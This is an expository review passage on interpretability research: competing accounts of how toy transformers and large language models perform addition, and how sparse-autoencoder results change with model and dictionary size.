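The score reaches its maximum of 1 when $c$ is the right answer.

For example, on a 12-hour clock, each hour is 30°, so 8 is at 240°, with coordinates (−0.5, −0.87), and 6 is at 180°, with coordinates (−1, 0). For 8 + 6, the identities give a cosine of (−0.5)(−1) − (−0.87)(0) = 0.5 and a sine of (−0.87)(−1) + (−0.5)(0) = 0.87. That point is at 60°, which is 2 o'clock. The answer 2 gets a score of 1, the answers 1 and 3 each get 0.87, and the answer 8 gets −1.

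With 113 hours the points are much closer together, and on a single circle with $k = 1$ the right answer would score only 0.0015 higher than its neighbours. The network avoids this problem by using five circles, with $k$ equal to 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. If all five count equally, the right answer scores 5 and its neighbours score about −2.

Nanda and colleagues checked the algorithm by editing the network's outputs. Removing any of the five frequencies made the loss much worse, while removing everything except those five reduced the loss by 70%. They also found the products from the identities in the MLP layer. For $k = 14$, for example, one direction in its activations contained 44.6 cos(*wa*)cos(*wb*) − 43.6 sin(*wa*)sin(*wb*). The two coefficients are nearly equal, and the identity requires them to be exactly equal.

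### The clock and the pizza

Small changes to the network can produce a different algorithm. In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) call Nanda's algorithm the Clock. They trained similar networks on a 59-hour version of the task, and in some of them they made attention constant, so that it could not depend on the numbers being added. These networks still put numbers on circles, but they averaged the points for the two numbers, a method the paper calls the Pizza algorithm.

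For 8 + 6, the average is (−0.75, −0.43), at an angle of 210°. This is half of 240° + 180°, so the network has to double the angle. It can do this without multiplying, because $|\cos t| - |\sin t|$ is close to $\cos 2t$ and ReLU neurons can compute absolute values. Here, 0.75 − 0.43 = 0.32, and the same calculation with the axes turned by 45° gives 0.61. The point (0.32, 0.61) is at about 63°, so the nearest hour is still 2.

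Averaging fails for numbers on opposite sides of the circle. The pairs 1 + 7, 2 + 8 and 3 + 9 all average to the centre, although their answers are 8, 10 and 0. In general, the Pizza score is the Clock score multiplied by a factor that shrinks as the two numbers approach opposite sides:

$$Q_{\text{pizza}} = \left|\cos\left(\frac{w(a-b)}{2}\right)\right| \cos(w(a+b-c))$$

Using several circles helps because two numbers that are opposite on one circle are usually not opposite on another. When Zhong and colleagues left a Pizza network with one circle, it got 32.8% of sums right, compared with 91.4% with three circles.

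After the researchers isolated a circle, the Clock formula explained about 75% of the variation in this network's outputs, and the Pizza formula explained 99%. Someone who knew only about the Clock could easily have accepted 75% as a good fit with some noise.

Width also affected which algorithm a network used for the same task. As Zhong's team made attention stronger, networks switched from Pizza to Clock, but wider networks needed stronger attention to switch. The researchers suggest that extra width helps the linear layers more than it helps attention.

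Many networks didn't fit either description. By the team's strict criterion, only 34% of one-layer networks arranged their numbers in circles, and the share was between 6% and 12% for networks with two to four layers. Some of the others arranged them along a line or a more complicated curve. The Clock would therefore have been a poor default assumption even for a four-layer toy model.

### What different toy networks share

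Chughtai, Chan and Nanda (2023), in *A Toy Model of Universality*, extended the Clock to other groups, which are sets of operations that can be combined, such as the 120 ways to reorder five objects. They found that a network converts each operation $a$ into a matrix $\rho(a)$ and multiplies the matrices, so that $\rho(a)\rho(b) = \rho(ab)$. It then scores each answer $c$ by

$$\mathrm{tr}\left(\rho(ab)\,\rho(c^{-1})\right)$$

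where $\mathrm{tr}$ is the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries and $c^{-1}$ is the operation that undoes $c$. For modular addition, the matrices are rotations and the score is $2\cos(w(a+b-c))$, which is twice the Clock score.

All the networks Chughtai and colleagues studied used this method, across seven groups, two architectures and four random seeds. But a group can have several suitable sets of matrices, and networks varied in which sets they learned and how many. They varied even across 50 training runs that differed only in random seed. Transformers also learned fewer sets than simpler networks, despite having more parameters. The researchers take this as evidence that networks share general principles but not specific features and circuits.

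Clock and Pizza both use circles but combine the two numbers differently, so whether they are different algorithms depends on how detailed the description is. McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025), in *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*, argue for a common algorithm at a more abstract level. The circles also appear outside transformers trained on symbols. *A Mechanistic Study of Algorithmic Generalization in Diffusion Models on Modular Arithmetic* (2026) found periodic features combined by trigonometric identities in an image-generating model that had learned modular addition from pictures.

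Sometimes researchers' tools make similar networks look different. In *Towards Empirical Interpretation of Internal Circuits and Properties in Grokked Transformers* (2024), networks trained on modular multiplication seemed to use every frequency equally, unlike those trained on addition. *The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026) reports that this was an artefact of analysing multiplication with a tool suited to addition. The network first converts each number to an exponent. For example, modulo 7, 2 equals $3^2$ and 6 equals $3^3$, so 2 × 6 equals $3^5$, which is 5. When the researchers analysed the network in terms of these exponents, they found a sparse Clock that adds them.

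### The number helix in language models

*Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition* (Kantamneni and Tegmark, 2025) studied how three language models add. On sums of two numbers from 0 to 99, GPT-J (6 billion parameters) was right 80.5% of the time, Pythia-6.9B 77.2% and Llama3.1-8B 98.0%.

They found that the models represent a number $a$ partly by its size and partly by its position on circles with periods of 2, 5, 10 and 100. Together these make nine coordinates: $a$ itself, plus $\cos(2\pi a/T)$ and $\sin(2\pi a/T)$ for each period $T$. Kantamneni and Tegmark call the resulting shape a generalised helix. This is how adding angles on it would solve 36 + 59:

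| Period | Angle for 36 | Angle for 59 | Angle for the sum | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0° | 180° | 180° | Odd |
| 5 | 72° | 288° | 0° | A multiple of 5 |
| 10 | 216° | 324° | 180° | Ends in 5 |
| 100 | 129.6° | 212.4° | 342° | 95 or 195 |

The size coordinate can then separate 95 from 195.

To test whether GPT-J uses the helix, the researchers changed the first number in a sum, then replaced the model's activation for that number with the point on the fitted helix for the original number. At the most effective layer, this raised the logit of the original answer by 7.21. Using the model's real activation for the original number raised it by 8.34, and using only the part of that activation in the nine directions where activations varied most raised it by 6.13. A helix fitted to numbers in a random order had no such effect, so the helix's flexibility alone doesn't explain the result.

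After finding the helix, Kantamneni and Tegmark drew on Nanda's toy network to propose that the models add using the Clock algorithm. In GPT-J, attention heads mostly in layers 9 to 14 bring the helices for $a$ and $b$ to the last token. MLP layers 14 to 18 build a helix for $a+b$, and layers 19 to 27 convert it into an answer. The evidence for the helix is good, but the evidence for the Clock is weaker because Kantamneni and Tegmark couldn't isolate the step that combines the two helices. They infer that the model uses the Clock because a helix for $a+b$ appears, but the Pizza algorithm or a table of memorised sums could also produce one.

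The helix also helps explain GPT-J's mistakes. More than 70% of the wrong numbers it gave were off by exactly 10. Numbers that are 10 apart share the same positions on the three smaller circles and are only 36° apart on the largest. The researchers found no sign that the model was failing to carry, since answers that were 10 too low were no more common when the last digits added up to more than 10. They concluded that the errors probably arise when the model reads the answer from the helix.

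The account fits Llama3.1-8B, the most accurate of the three models, least well, since the helix for the sum had a weaker effect on the answer there than in the other two. Kantamneni and Tegmark suggest that Llama's different MLP design lets it use additional methods.

### A bag of heuristics

In *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024) reached a different conclusion about some of the same models. They studied GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B, Llama3-8B and Llama3-70B. In Llama3-8B, six attention heads were enough for addition, and the main ones each copied one of the two numbers or the plus sign to the last position. MLP neurons in the upper half of the model then produced the answer.

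About 200 neurons (1.5%) in each of these layers were enough to reproduce most of the model's performance. Each seemed to follow a narrow rule. One responded when the sum was between about 240 and 270, another when it ended in 64, and another when either number left a remainder of 2 after division by 5. Each neuron slightly raised the probability of certain answers, and the right answer got the most support overall. Nikankin and colleagues call this a bag of heuristics and argue that the models use neither a single algorithm nor memorised answers.

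They sorted 91% of the most important neurons into such rules. Removing all the neurons for one rule reduced accuracy from a baseline of 95% by an average of 29 percentage points on the problems the rule applied to, and by less on other problems. This shows that the neurons matter for the problems their rules describe, but the neurons could still be parts of one algorithm.

The heuristics account explains errors less well. On average, more neurons applied to the problems Llama3-8B got wrong than to those it got right, and the neurons supported the right answer only slightly more strongly when the model succeeded. The helix account at least explains why GPT-J's wrong answers are often off by 10.

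The study also found similar results in Llama3-8B and Llama3-70B, including the same general division of work between attention heads and MLP neurons. The larger model has almost nine times as many parameters but didn't use an obviously different method. Both models got 97% of additions right, though, so the similarity might not extend to sizes at which only one model can add.

### How Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59

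In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) studied Claude 3.5 Haiku using a method from a companion paper, *Circuit Tracing*. They trained a replacement for the model's MLP layers that reproduces the layers' outputs using only a few active latents out of 30 million, then traced how the latents influence each other and the answer. To label an addition latent, they plotted its activity on all 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99.

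Two main paths work in parallel to compute 36 + 59. One estimates the size of the answer. A latent for adding something near 57 feeds into one for adding a number near 36 to a number near 60, which activates a latent for sums near 92. The other path finds the last digit. Latents for a number ending in 6 and a number ending in 9 activate a lookup latent for that combination, which activates a latent for sums ending in 5.

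The model combines "near 92" with "ends in 5" to get 95. The next closest number ending in 5 is 85, so the estimate can be several units off without changing the answer. The model doesn't have to carry a one from the last digit to the tens, as people do on paper. But when Lindsey and colleagues asked Claude how it got the answer, it described carrying the one. A model's explanation of its own method is therefore poor evidence of what happens inside it.

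The same lookup latent is active in text that doesn't look like arithmetic. In a citation to volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*, it helps the model predict the year 1995, apparently by adding 36 to 1959, the year before the journal was founded. Replacing the latent for 6 + 9 with one for 9 + 9 changed the prediction to 1998. This is strong evidence that the latent helps determine the last digit, and that the model reuses its addition circuit in other settings.

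Lindsey and colleagues report that their method gave satisfying insight for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried. The method also takes the model's attention patterns as given, so it doesn't explain why attention heads select the right numbers.

### Why the explanations differ

The studies looked at different models, problems and parts of the network:

| Study | Main model | Numbers added | Unit of analysis | Explanation |
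|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nanda and colleagues | One-layer toy | 0–112, wrapping round | Frequencies | Clock |
| Kantamneni and Tegmark | GPT-J | 0–99 | Directions fitted to a helix | Clock-like method |
| Nikankin and colleagues | Llama3-8B | 0–300 | Single neurons | Many narrow rules |
| Lindsey and colleagues | Claude 3.5 Haiku | 0–99 | Latents | Estimate plus last digit |

GPT-J's accuracy depended heavily on the choice of problems. It got 80.5% of additions right in Kantamneni and Tegmark's study but only 23% in Nikankin's. Nikankin's team gave the model only the problem, while Kantamneni and Tegmark added the instruction "Output ONLY a number." Nikankin's team also used larger numbers, from 0 to 300, and only about one in nine of the possible pairs in that range has both numbers below 100. GPT-J seems to represent three-digit numbers differently from smaller ones, so the two teams may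 have been studying partly different mechanisms in the same model.

The unit of analysis also affects how a model appears to add. A neuron that responds to sums ending in 5 looks like a narrow rule, but it could be responding to one position on the circle with period 10. If a neuron responds to sums with 5 as the tens digit, its response repeats every 100, like the largest circle. Claude's last-digit path resembles the circle with period 10, and its estimate could come from the largest circle and the size coordinate. Training the latents to be sparse may also make a continuous circle look like a table with separate entries.

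These descriptions could all be true of one model, but they differ on how it combines the two numbers. Moving the activation for 36 halfway towards 37 on the circle with period 10 would be one test. The sum's position should move by the same amount if the model adds angles, but should stay at 5 and then jump to 6 if it uses a strict lookup table.

### What the toy network predicted

After Kantamneni and Tegmark found that language models represent numbers using circles, they took a useful hypothesis about how the models add from the toy network. The specific frequencies didn't carry over. The language models use periods of 2, 5, 10 and 100, which suit decimal numbers, while the toy network's five frequencies have no connection to the decimal system.

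The toy model also gave no reason to look for an estimate of the answer's size. It added numbers modulo 113, where 112 is next to 0, so a rough estimate of size is useless. A researcher who looked only for circles in Claude might have found the last-digit path and missed the one that estimates size.

A different toy model would have suggested looking for other mechanisms in larger models. In *Understanding Addition In Transformers*, Quirke and Barez (2023) trained a one-layer transformer on ordinary addition of multi-digit numbers. The model processed the digits in parallel and used different algorithms for different positions. This is closer than the Clock to Claude's separate treatment of the last digit, even though this model also has only one layer. Size alone therefore can't explain the mismatch between the Clock and Claude, because the task also changed.

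The way a model splits numbers into tokens is another possible cause. The Llama 3 models read any number up to 999 as one token, but Gemma-2-9B reads each digit separately, so it has to combine the digits. Kantamneni and Tegmark expect such models to use modified algorithms, and Nikankin's team warns that its own conclusions might not apply to them. *Disentangling Mathematical Reasoning in LLMs* (2026) still describes a unified understanding of arithmetic in language models as an open problem.

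## How sparse-autoencoder results change with model size

Researchers can train a sparse autoencoder (SAE) on a language model of any size, so they can use SAEs to check whether larger models contain more features than smaller ones. If larger models do, the number of distinct, useful latents should keep rising as models grow. Model size, measured in parameters, is easy to confuse with dictionary size, which is the number of latents in the SAE. Most studies have enlarged the dictionary while keeping the same model.

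### A scaling law for dictionaries

The standard SAE objective includes a penalty that pushes latent values towards zero. Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, replaced it with a rule that keeps the $k$ largest latents on each token and sets the rest to zero:

$$z = \mathrm{TopK}\big(W_{\text{enc}}(x - b)\big), \qquad \hat{x} = W_{\text{dec}}\,z + b$$

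Here $x$ is the model's activation vector, $\hat{x}$ is the reconstruction, $W_{\text{enc}}$ and $W_{\text{dec}}$ are learned matrices and $b$ is a learned offset. Training minimises only the reconstruction error, $\lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert_2^2$. Fixing $k$ lets researchers compare dictionaries of different sizes at the same sparsity. It also avoids the penalty's side effect of making the latent values too small.

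The team, which worked at OpenAI, trained SAEs with different numbers of latents $n$ on GPT-4's activations until they stopped improving, then fitted this law:

$$L(n,k) = \exp(\alpha + \beta_k \ln k + \beta_n \ln n + \gamma \ln k \ln n) + \exp(\zeta + \eta \ln k)$$

$L$ is the reconstruction error divided by the error from always predicting the average activation, so a value of 0.4 means that the SAE leaves 40% of the variation unexplained. The first term shrinks as the dictionary grows. The second is the error that would remain with unlimited latents. The other symbols are fitted constants. In the second term, $\eta$ is −0.085 and $\zeta$ is −1.32. In the first, $\gamma$ is −0.042, $\beta_n$ is −0.017, $\beta_k$ is 0.26 and $\alpha$ is −0.50. For $k = 32$, the law simplifies to

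$$L \approx 1.49\,n^{-0.163} + 0.20$$

These are the errors that the law gives for a few dictionaries:

| Latents $n$ | Error with $k = 32$ | Error with $k = 128$ |
|---|---|---|
| 32,768 | 0.47 | 0.39 |
| 131,072 | 0.42 | 0.34 |
| 1,048,576 | 0.36 | 0.28 |
| Unlimited | 0.20 | 0.18 |

With $k = 32$, doubling the dictionary reduces the first term by only about 11%, so halving it takes about 71 times as many latents. Gao and colleagues suggest that the remaining error may come from noise or from structure in the activations that an SAE can't describe.

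Low reconstruction error doesn't guarantee a useful dictionary. An infinitely large dictionary could have a latent for every possible activation vector, so it could reconstruct each one perfectly with a single latent but reveal nothing about the model. Gao and colleagues therefore also tested whether latents matched known concepts, whether simple explanations predicted their activity, and whether removing them had narrow effects. These measures generally improved with dictionary size, but the main results came from GPT-2 Small.

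### Larger models need more latents

Gao and colleagues also trained SAEs on a series of smaller models with the same architecture and training setup as GPT-4. With $k$ fixed at 32, larger models needed more latents to reach the same error, and the error fell more slowly as latents were added. Because the models shared a design, this is one of the cleanest SAE comparisons between model sizes.

The result would fit larger models storing more features, but it could also arise if larger models use more features per token while $k$, the number of latents an SAE can activate per token, stays the same. Suppose a small model has 30 features active on a typical token and a large model has 60. An SAE with $k = 32$ can cover all of the small model's active features but only about half of the large model's, however many latents it has to choose from. The larger model would then appear to need a bigger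 dictionary when it needed a higher $k$. Researchers could separate the two explanations by choosing $k$ for each model individually.

The team trained its largest SAE, which had 16 million latents, on 40 billion tokens of GPT-4 activations. Large SAEs often contain many dead latents, which never activate and so waste capacity. Two changes to training kept the share of dead latents to 7%, whereas up to 90% died in some experiments without them. Many of the remaining latents responded to several unrelated things, especially in GPT-4.

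Gao and colleagues also warn that explanations of latents can score well even when they are too broad. One latent in earlier work activated at the end of "don't stop" and "can't stop". An explanation that covered every use of "stop" still scored well, because the scoring method barely penalized false positives. They expect this problem to get worse as dictionaries grow and latents become more specific.

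### Three dictionaries for Claude 3 Sonnet

Anthropic showed in 2023 that SAEs could find interpretable latents in a one-layer transformer. Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) then tested whether the method would work on a commercial model by training three SAEs on the middle layer of Claude 3 Sonnet (*Scaling Monosemanticity*). They counted a latent as dead if it never activated on a sample of 10 million tokens, so a latent for something too rare to appear in the sample could also count as dead.

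| Latents | Dead | Live latents |
|---|---|---|
| 1,048,576 | 2% | About 1 million |
| 4,194,304 | 35% | About 2.7 million |
| 33,554,432 | 65% | About 12 million |

Many of the latents had clear meanings, and some had the effects their meanings suggested. For example, one latent activated on code for functions that add numbers, including functions that only called another function to do the adding. When the researchers forced it on while Claude was reading a function that multiplied 1 by 2, Claude gave the answer 3 and explained that the function returned a sum. The latents also responded to images of what they represented, although the SAEs were trained only on text.

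The basic method therefore carried over from a toy model to a commercial one, but the dictionaries were far from complete. Claude could list all the London boroughs, yet the researchers found latents for only about 60% of them in the largest dictionary. They then checked 100 to 200 each of chemical elements, cities, animals and foods, and found that whether a concept had a latent depended largely on how often it appeared in the training text. A concept had an even chance of having a latent when its frequency was slightly below one divided by the number of live latents. If that pattern continues, a dictionary would need about a billion live latents to have an even chance of including a concept that appears once in a billion tokens.

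A model can have a concept that has no latent of its own in the SAE, and the SAE may still represent that concept through a combination of latents. Templeton and colleagues point out that latents for "large non-capital city" and "in New York state" would together identify New York City. They still thought that Claude probably had orders of magnitude more features than they had found. Finding all of them with their current methods would have taken much more computing power than training Claude.

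### SAEs on much larger models

Since then, researchers have applied SAEs to much larger open models. The interpretability company Goodfire released SAEs for two Llama models in *Announcing Open-Source SAEs for Llama 3.3 70B and Llama 3.1 8B* and for the 671-billion-parameter DeepSeek R1 in *Under the Hood of a Reasoning Model*. In 2026, Goodfire trained one on Kimi K2 Thinking, a mixture-of-experts model with a trillion parameters.

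The work on Kimi shows how much engineering sparse autoencoders take at this scale. According to Goodfire's *Interpretability Infrastructure at Frontier Scale*, one layer's activations for 3 billion tokens took up about 33 terabytes after compression. Collecting them at 100 tokens a second would have taken over a year. Goodfire modified software built for serving large models and processed 14,000 tokens a second on each machine, so ten machines could finish in six hours. The resulting latents could steer the model's written reasoning as it worked. The post doesn't give the dictionary's size or measure how much of the model's behaviour the dictionary preserves.

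Dictionaries haven't grown nearly as fast as the models. *Qwen-Scope* (2026) covers every layer of seven Qwen models, while Templeton's team studied a single layer, but its dictionaries have only about 32,000 to 128,000 latents. Its standard design uses 16 latents for every number in the activation vector, so the dictionary for the 27-billion-parameter Qwen3.5 model is 2.5 times as large as the one for the 2-billion-parameter version. If larger models need more latents to reach the same error, as GPT-4 did, the larger model's SAE probably misses more.

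The amount of data used to train SAEs also varies widely. Goodfire reports that tens of millions of tokens can be enough for smaller models, but that a model like Kimi needs billions. Goodfire used 3 billion for Kimi, less than a tenth of what Gao's team used for GPT-4. If an SAE on a trillion-parameter model has no latent for a concept, the dictionary may just be too small or too briefly trained.

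### Splitting and absorption

Larger dictionaries also split concepts that smaller ones represent with a single latent, which is called feature splitting. In Claude 3 Sonnet, one latent for San Francisco in the smallest dictionary became two in the next and eleven in the largest. The two larger dictionaries also had latents for earthquakes with no apparent counterpart in the smallest. *Stitching SAEs of different sizes* found the same mixture in GPT-2 and Pythia-410M, where some latents in larger dictionaries resembled those in smaller ones and others were new.

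Feature splitting makes it hard to count features by counting latents. Eleven San Francisco latents could correspond to eleven concepts that Claude represents separately, or to parts of a single concept. A sparse autoencoder might need more latents for a larger model because the model represents more concepts, or because it represents each one in more detail.

Absorption is a different problem, in which a specific latent replaces a general one on some inputs. For example, the latent for words beginning with "e" may fail to activate on "elephant" because the latent for "elephant" also represents its first letter. Training can favor this gap. Suppose "elephant" activates two perpendicular directions, one for "begins with e" and one for "elephant", each with a strength of 1. Two separate latents would have values adding up to 2, while a single latent pointing halfway between the directions could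 reconstruct the same vector with a value of $\sqrt{2}$, or about 1.41. The standard penalty on the sum of latent values is therefore lower if the SAE uses only the combined latent. In a TopK SAE, the combined latent frees one of the $k$ places for another latent.

A safety researcher who relies on a general deception latent could miss cases that more specific latents have absorbed. Larger dictionaries have room for more of these specific latents, so an explanation that works well in a small dictionary may have more exceptions in a large one.

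### When extra latents don't find new features

SAEs represent each feature as a direction, but some features are curved. For example, language models represent numbers and days of the week in circles. An SAE can cover a circle with latents that each respond to a short arc, and adding latents shortens the arcs and slightly improves reconstruction.

Michaud, Gorton and McGrath (2025), in *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds*, asked how this would affect large dictionaries. (A feature manifold is a feature that occupies a curve or surface instead of a single direction.) They treat training as a choice of how many latents $n_i$ to spend on each feature $i$, so as to minimise

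$$\sum_i p_i\,L_i(n_i), \qquad \text{where } \sum_i n_i = N$$

Here $p_i$ is how often feature $i$ appears, $L_i(n_i)$ is the loss that remains when the feature has $n_i$ latents, and $N$ is the total number of latents. If every feature is a single direction, each needs only one latent, so the SAE covers the most common features first and $N$ latents cover $N$ features.

Now suppose that extra latents keep improving the reconstruction of each feature, with $L_i(n_i) = n_i^{-\beta}$. Suppose also that the $i$-th most common feature appears with a frequency proportional to $i^{-(1+\alpha)}$. The number of features found, $D(N)$, then follows one of two patterns:

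$$D(N) \propto N \;\text{ if } \alpha < \beta, \qquad D(N) \propto N^{(1+\beta)/(1+\alpha)} \;\text{ if } \beta < \alpha$$

In the second case, small improvements to common features are worth more than finding rare ones. With $\alpha = 0.5$ and $\beta = 0.05$, the exponent is 0.7, so a dictionary ten times as large finds only five times as many features, and one a thousand times as large finds about 126 times as many. A single curved feature can be enough to cause the problem. In one simulation where only the most common feature behaved this way, an SAE with 100 million latents found just 3 million features.

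The reconstruction error falls smoothly whether the SAE keeps learning new features (as $N^{-\alpha}$) or mostly splits the ones it has (as $N^{-\beta}$). So even if a larger SAE's error exactly matches the value extrapolated from the scaling law, that doesn't show whether its extra latents represent new features.

Michaud and colleagues leave open whether real SAEs have this problem. They speculatively estimated $\alpha$ at about 0.5 to 0.7 from SAEs on Gemma models, and measured a $\beta$ of about 0.05 when they trained SAEs on points from hollow spheres with six to eight dimensions. Together, these values would put SAEs in the bad case. But when they also let the feature's strength vary, which they consider more realistic, extra latents stopped helping after about two per dimension. They also found few pairs of nearly identical latents in an SAE on Gemma-2-2B, but more in an SAE on the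 image classifier InceptionV1.

The results from Claude 3 Sonnet are also mildly reassuring. As the number of live latents grew from 1 million to 12 million, the frequency a concept needed to get its own latent fell in roughly inverse proportion. If curved features had been taking up a growing share of the dictionary, that frequency should have fallen more slowly. However, the test covered only concepts that a single word can name.

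Curved features spread over many latents in at least one real model. Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, trained five kinds of SAE on one layer of Llama 3.1 8B and looked at concepts such as years, colours and temperatures. Reconstructing each concept took many more latents than the concept had dimensions. In most of the SAEs, some of the latents for years responded to the last digit and others carried information about the decade. The activations themselves formed a smooth curve, so researchers could mistake separate latents for separate rules, as they could for addition.

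### Different seeds give different dictionaries

If an SAE recovers the features that a model really uses, training it again from different random starting weights should give the same latents. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained pairs of SAEs that differed only in this way, on the same model and with the same data in the same order. They matched the latents of each pair so as to make the matched directions as similar as possible overall. They counted a latent as shared if its encoder and decoder directions both had the same partner, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7. (Cosine similarity is 1 for identical directions and 0 for directions at right angles.)

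Two SAEs with 32,768 latents trained on Pythia-160M shared 42% of them, while two with about 131,000 latents trained on Llama 3 8B shared 30%. Among nine SAEs trained on Pythia-160M, about 35% of the latents in a typical one appeared in none of the others. Some of these latents had good explanations, so any one SAE probably misses interpretable latents that another would find.

Paulo and Belrose report that SAEs trained with different random seeds have less feature overlap in larger models, but their Llama SAEs also had more latents. Overlap also fell when they increased the number of latents on Pythia-160M alone, so the difference between the two models could come mostly from the number of latents. Longer training increased overlap, and SAEs trained with an L1 penalty were more consistent across seeds than TopK SAEs.

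In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) looked more closely at the latents that fail to reappear. They trained 96 SAEs with 16,384 latents each on one layer of GPT-2. On average, a latent from one SAE had a close match in about 75% of the others. This is higher than Paulo and Belrose's figures partly because the test compared only decoder directions and let several latents match the same partner, which made matches easier to find.

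Most latents reappeared either nearly every time or almost never. The unstable ones tended to respond to capital letters, punctuation or fragments of words. The researchers removed four unstable latents for every stable one, because the unstable ones activate so rarely. Removing the unstable latents still did much less damage to the reconstruction and to the model's predictions.

The unstable latents of each SAE still occupied much the same region of the activation space, but divided it up differently, so they weren't simply noise. Bhalla and colleagues offer one possible reason. An SAE can split a curve into arcs in many equally good ways, and its starting weights may determine which split it learns. If so, a researcher could expect the region to reappear in a second SAE, but not the individual latents.

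*Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) likewise concludes that SAEs can function the same way without having reproducible features. A good reconstruction score therefore doesn't show that a latent will reappear. Retraining the SAE is a more direct check, and researchers could use it on models they don't yet understand because it doesn't require knowing what the latent means.

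### Interpretable latents in random networks

A latent can also have a good explanation without reflecting anything the model learned. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained SAEs on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and on copies with random weights. They asked a language model to explain each latent from text that activated it. They then marked words in new examples and asked the language model to judge from the explanation which words had been marked correctly.

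In many cases, explanations of latents scored about as well for random networks as for trained ones. When the researchers gave a trained model fresh random noise in place of each word, the explanations did little better than guessing, so the scores did reflect a complete lack of structure. Because random networks keep much of the structure of their input, an SAE can find a latent for the word "lion" in a network that has learned nothing about lions.

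Comparing a trained model's interpretability scores with a random model's was a check that worked on a small model but failed on larger ones. In 2023, Bricken and colleagues found that the scores clearly separated a trained one-layer transformer from a random one. Heap and colleagues still saw lower scores for the random version of Pythia-70M, but the gap was narrower for Pythia-6.9B. The larger models also had larger dictionaries, with 64 latents for every number in the activation vector. Heap and colleagues suggest that larger dictionaries have more specific latents, which make the scoring task easier. Dictionary size could therefore partly explain the narrower gap.

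Trained and random networks did differ in the variety of words their latents responded to. In trained networks, this variety increased in later layers, as one would expect of more abstract concepts, while latents in random networks mostly kept responding to one or a few particular words. Someone reviewing a list of latents from a large model should therefore pay most attention to those that respond to many different words with a shared meaning.

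### Lost performance as lost training compute

To measure what an SAE leaves out, researchers can replace a model's activations with the SAE's reconstruction and see how much worse the model predicts text. They often compare the damage with the damage from setting the activations to zero:

$$\text{loss recovered} = \frac{L_{\text{zero}} - L_{\text{SAE}}}{L_{\text{zero}} - L_{\text{model}}}$$

The 16-million-latent SAE on GPT-4 scored 98.2% on this measure. But the baseline sets the whole residual stream to zero, which ruins a model's predictions, so even a poor reconstruction can score well. Gao and colleagues preferred to measure the compute needed to train a model to the same loss. Matching the loss of GPT-4 with the SAE inserted would take 10% of the compute used to pretrain GPT-4.

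The two figures are compatible because loss falls slowly as compute increases. Suppose loss is proportional to $C^{-0.05}$, where $C$ is training compute, and a model's loss rises from 2 to 2.2 with the SAE and to 12 with zeroed activations. The SAE recovers 98% of the loss, but an ordinary model would need only $(2.2/2)^{-20}$, or about 15%, of the original compute to reach a loss of 2.2.

The same increase in loss is equivalent to losing a larger share of training compute in a stronger model. If an SAE raises a weaker model's loss from 4 to 4.2, the new loss is what the model would reach with 38% of its original compute. Each further improvement takes much more compute once the loss is low, so an error that looks small in a strong model could erase much of its advantage over weaker models.

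This is a good reason to report the compute figure, especially when comparing models of different sizes. But the conversion needs a reliable curve of loss against compute, which outsiders often don't have. GPT-4 with an SAE inserted could also be better at some tasks and worse at others than a model trained with a tenth of the compute, even though their losses match.

*Your SAE looks solved. Your model disagrees*, a 2026 blog post, made a small direct comparison of SAEs on middle layers of Pythia-70M and Pythia-410M, with eight active latents per token. The SAE explained 81% of the variance in the smaller model and 96% in the larger one, but inserting the reconstruction raised the smaller model's loss by 66% and the larger model's by 77%. The uncertainty ranges overlapped and each SAE was trained on only 10 million tokens, although the difference was in the same direction at other sparsity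 levels. It is therefore risky to claim that SAEs work better on larger models based on variance explained.

### Tests on practical tasks

An SAE that reconstructs activations poorly could still be useful if it kept the information people need. Google DeepMind's interpretability team tested this in 2025 by trying to detect harmful intent in users' prompts. Classifiers that used SAE latents did worse than ordinary linear probes on the model's activations, particularly on kinds of prompts they had not been trained on. The team decided to give SAE research a lower priority.

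The linear probes had an advantage because they could use everything in the activations, including whatever the SAE left out, and because the researchers knew in advance what they wanted to detect. Templeton and colleagues argue that SAEs are more useful for finding things nobody thought to look for. In a few case studies with only a handful of examples, they also compared latents with directions made by subtracting average activations. They couldn't interpret any of those directions, and most failed to steer Claude as expected, even where latents succeeded. The two sets of results are consistent if SAEs help most when researchers have few labelled examples or don't know which concept matters.

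A larger dictionary doesn't necessarily improve probing results. Gao's team found that larger dictionaries on GPT-2 Small generally had latents that better matched 61 known classifications. But when Goodfire varied dictionary size by a factor of 16 at one site in one model, probing scores ranged only from 0.775 to 0.792, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The lower reconstruction error of a larger dictionary may therefore bring little practical benefit.

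### Which results compare models of different sizes

Only a few of these findings come from comparing models, and in most cases something else changed along with the model.

| Finding | Models compared | Main complication |
|---|---|---|
| Larger models need more latents for the same error (Gao and colleagues) | A series up to GPT-4 with a shared design | All SAEs used 32 active latents |
| SAEs with different seeds share fewer latents in larger models (Paulo and Belrose) | Several, including Pythia-160M and Llama 3 8B | Model family and dictionary size also changed |
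| Interpretability scores separate trained and random networks less well in larger models (Heap and colleagues) | Pythia, 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters | Dictionaries grew with the models |
| A better reconstruction does more damage to the larger model's loss (2026 blog post) | Pythia-70M and Pythia-410M | Little training and overlapping uncertainty ranges |

The fitted scaling law, the splitting of the San Francisco feature and the link between a concept's frequency and its latent all come from changing the dictionary on a single model. Michaud's predictions about curved features come from theory and simulations, and Bhalla's evidence for them comes from one size of Llama. Google DeepMind's result is about how useful SAEs are on a particular task, so it doesn't show whether they become more or less useful as models grow.

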